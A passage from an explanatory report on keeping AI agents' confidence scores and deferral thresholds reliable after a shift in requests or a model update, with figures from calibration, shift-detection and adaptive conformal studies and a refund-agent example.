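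Performance on familiar data is a poor guide to which method will work on new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested ways of calibrating a model's confidence without labelled answers. When the language of the questions changed, its main method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw output probabilities. But another version did well on familiar data and then did worse than the raw probabilities when the type of mathematics changed.

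Training a model to assess itself may transfer better to new questions than fitting a separate predictor. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the separate classifier ranked answers less well when the questions changed, but the model trained with the new reward ranked them almost as well as before. Yang and colleagues' results were more mixed. Models trained on science assessed themselves on mathematics almost as well as models trained on mathematics. But the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.51 on science after training on mathematics, compared with 0.64 after training on science.

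Calibration transfers less well than ranking to new tasks. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The training also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but noticeable errors remained. In Damani and colleagues' study, the trained model and the classifier were both much less well calibrated on new questions.

Neither approach is clearly better when tasks or models change. Predictors that learned which kinds of question a model gets wrong lose the most accuracy when the questions change. Predictors that use the model's own signals hold up better, and the ranking that has held up best so far comes from a small model trained to judge itself. A company that rents a closed model can't count on being able to train it this way, and without that training, the model's judgments of itself may be inaccurate even before the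 tasks change.

The company can more easily tell when a simple rule is unreliable. If no refund in its records exceeded $500, it knows that the rule's estimate for a $2,000 refund is a guess. It doesn't know what data a rented model was trained on, so it can't identify unfamiliar requests in the same way. However, a model can read an announcement that the refund policy has changed, while the rule won't reflect the change until someone refits it.

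### Recalibrating on fresh cases

The easiest remedy is to check a small random sample of new cases and use it to correct the probabilities. Molas recommends a few hundred cases. Islam found that 50 labelled messages cut Jev's median calibration error from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400, it fell only to 0.058, because the correction, temperature scaling, adjusts only one number. Rafe and Das used Platt scaling to cut the error on crash reports from 0.023 to 0.007, measured on reports they hadn't used to fit it.

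If only the success rate has changed, the company just has to estimate the new rate. Suppose it checks 200 random proposals and finds 120 right. The estimated success rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 67%. A score that used to mean a 95% chance of being right now means a chance between 70% and 81%. This range is imprecise, but it's enough to show that such cases should go to a clerk.

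Rare outcomes need larger samples. Jev got about a fifth of the banking messages wrong, so a sample of 50 contained about 10 mistakes. If an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, 50 cases will contain one mistake on average. Even with 2,416 judgements, Rafe and Das had too few positive examples to fit a separate correction for 5 of their 16 questions.

Setting a strict threshold takes even more evidence. After retraining their models on new tasks, Saeed and colleagues set a new threshold for each task from 160 checked cases. On questions about financial news, the larger model released only 22 of 300 answers, and 6 of those were wrong, an error rate of 27% against a target of 10%. If the link between facts and success has changed, the company has to refit the rule, not just recalibrate it.

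### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Checking outcomes takes time, so it would help to detect a change from the inputs alone. Saeed and colleagues tested several detectors on streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 changed ones. One measured how far each input was from familiar inputs, another tracked the model's confidence, and a third counted how often the model chose each answer. The table shows how often each detector detected the change with the 4-billion-parameter model.

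| What changed | Distance from familiar inputs | Model's confidence | Mix of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Many requests fit none of the main options | 98% | 94% | 98% |
| How often each answer is correct | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Wording, order or number of options | 0% | 8% | 64% |

New subjects were easy to spot, often within a dozen cases. But when the mix of correct answers changed, each question still looked familiar and the model stayed just as confident, so only the count of chosen answers revealed the change. For refunds, such a change might be a rise in the share of requests that the agent should refuse. Counting the agent's approvals and refusals takes so little effort that every company should do it. The detector also raised a false alarm in 10% of streams with no change, so an alarm should lead to a check rather than an immediate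 refit.

Unfamiliar cases aren't always the ones the model gets wrong. Distance from familiar inputs, used alone to predict mistakes, had an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. Some new tasks were easy. Others, such as MMLU exam questions, looked familiar, but the models got many of them wrong with high confidence. After an alarm, Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold. On MMLU, this reduced the share of streams with an error rate above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

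### Letting the threshold move

The basic conformal method fails under a shift because it assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a version that keeps adjusting as outcomes arrive. They designed it for predictions that take the form of a set of possible answers, but the same idea works for a deferral threshold. After each request, the company sets

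new threshold = old threshold + γ × (m − α).

Here m is 1 if the agent went ahead and was wrong, and 0 otherwise. The target α is the acceptable share of requests that end in a wrong automatic decision, and γ sets how fast the threshold moves. With α at 2% and γ at 0.01, each mistake raises the threshold by 0.0098, and any other request lowers it by 0.0002. The threshold stays level overall if one request in 50 ends in a mistake.

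Mistakes are limited because once the threshold passes 1, the agent defers on everything and can't make another mistake until the threshold comes back down. If the threshold starts at 0.95, the agent can make at most 25 wrong automatic decisions in the first 1,000 requests, compared with the 20 that the target alone would allow. This limit holds for any requests, however bad the predictor is.

As *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, this guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream. Suppose 2,500 easy requests pass without a mistake, which lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.45. If a new type of request then arrives that always scores 0.6 and always fails, the agent will make 16 mistakes in a row before it starts to defer. The company can prevent this by never letting the threshold fall below the one it derived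 from its costs, which can only reduce the number of mistakes.

The method also requires prompt feedback on whether each automatic decision was right. A refund department that gets this feedback from a senior clerk a month later would be adjusting its threshold to last month's requests. If the clerk checks only 1 automatic decision in 20, each mistake found has to count as 20, and a single one would raise the threshold by 0.20. The company would have to choose a much smaller γ, and the threshold would then adapt more slowly.

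### After a model update

The company usually knows when it replaces the model behind its agent, so it can act before anything goes wrong. The simplest policy is to send every proposal to a clerk until the company has enough outcomes to recheck the predictor.

Suppose the company does this for 500 requests, of which the old predictor would have let 320 through. If the update is harmless and 3% of those 320 are wrong, the extra reviews prevent about 10 mistakes, worth 192 reviews, for a net loss of 128 reviews. If the update has raised their error rate to 24%, the extra reviews prevent about 77 mistakes, worth 1,536 reviews, for a net gain of 1,216. On average, the policy gains more than it loses if at least one update in ten raises the error rate that much, as long as the clerks catch the mistakes. It also produces 500 outcomes for recalibration.

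A refund company can do part of this work before the update. It can run the new version on old requests whose correct decisions the company already knows, compare the answers with those decisions, and recalibrate the predictor on the results. This costs little and puts no customer at risk, but old requests can't show whether customers have started asking for different things. After the four health systems switched to the new sepsis model, they similarly kept calculating the old model's scores in the background, which let researchers compare the two models on the same patients.

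Replaying old cases is harder for a coding agent, because its actions change the files and systems it uses in the next step. The company would need a copy of the whole environment for each test. Until it has run enough of these tests, it should make the new version ask before any action that would be hard to reverse, even if the old version had performed well enough to act without asking.
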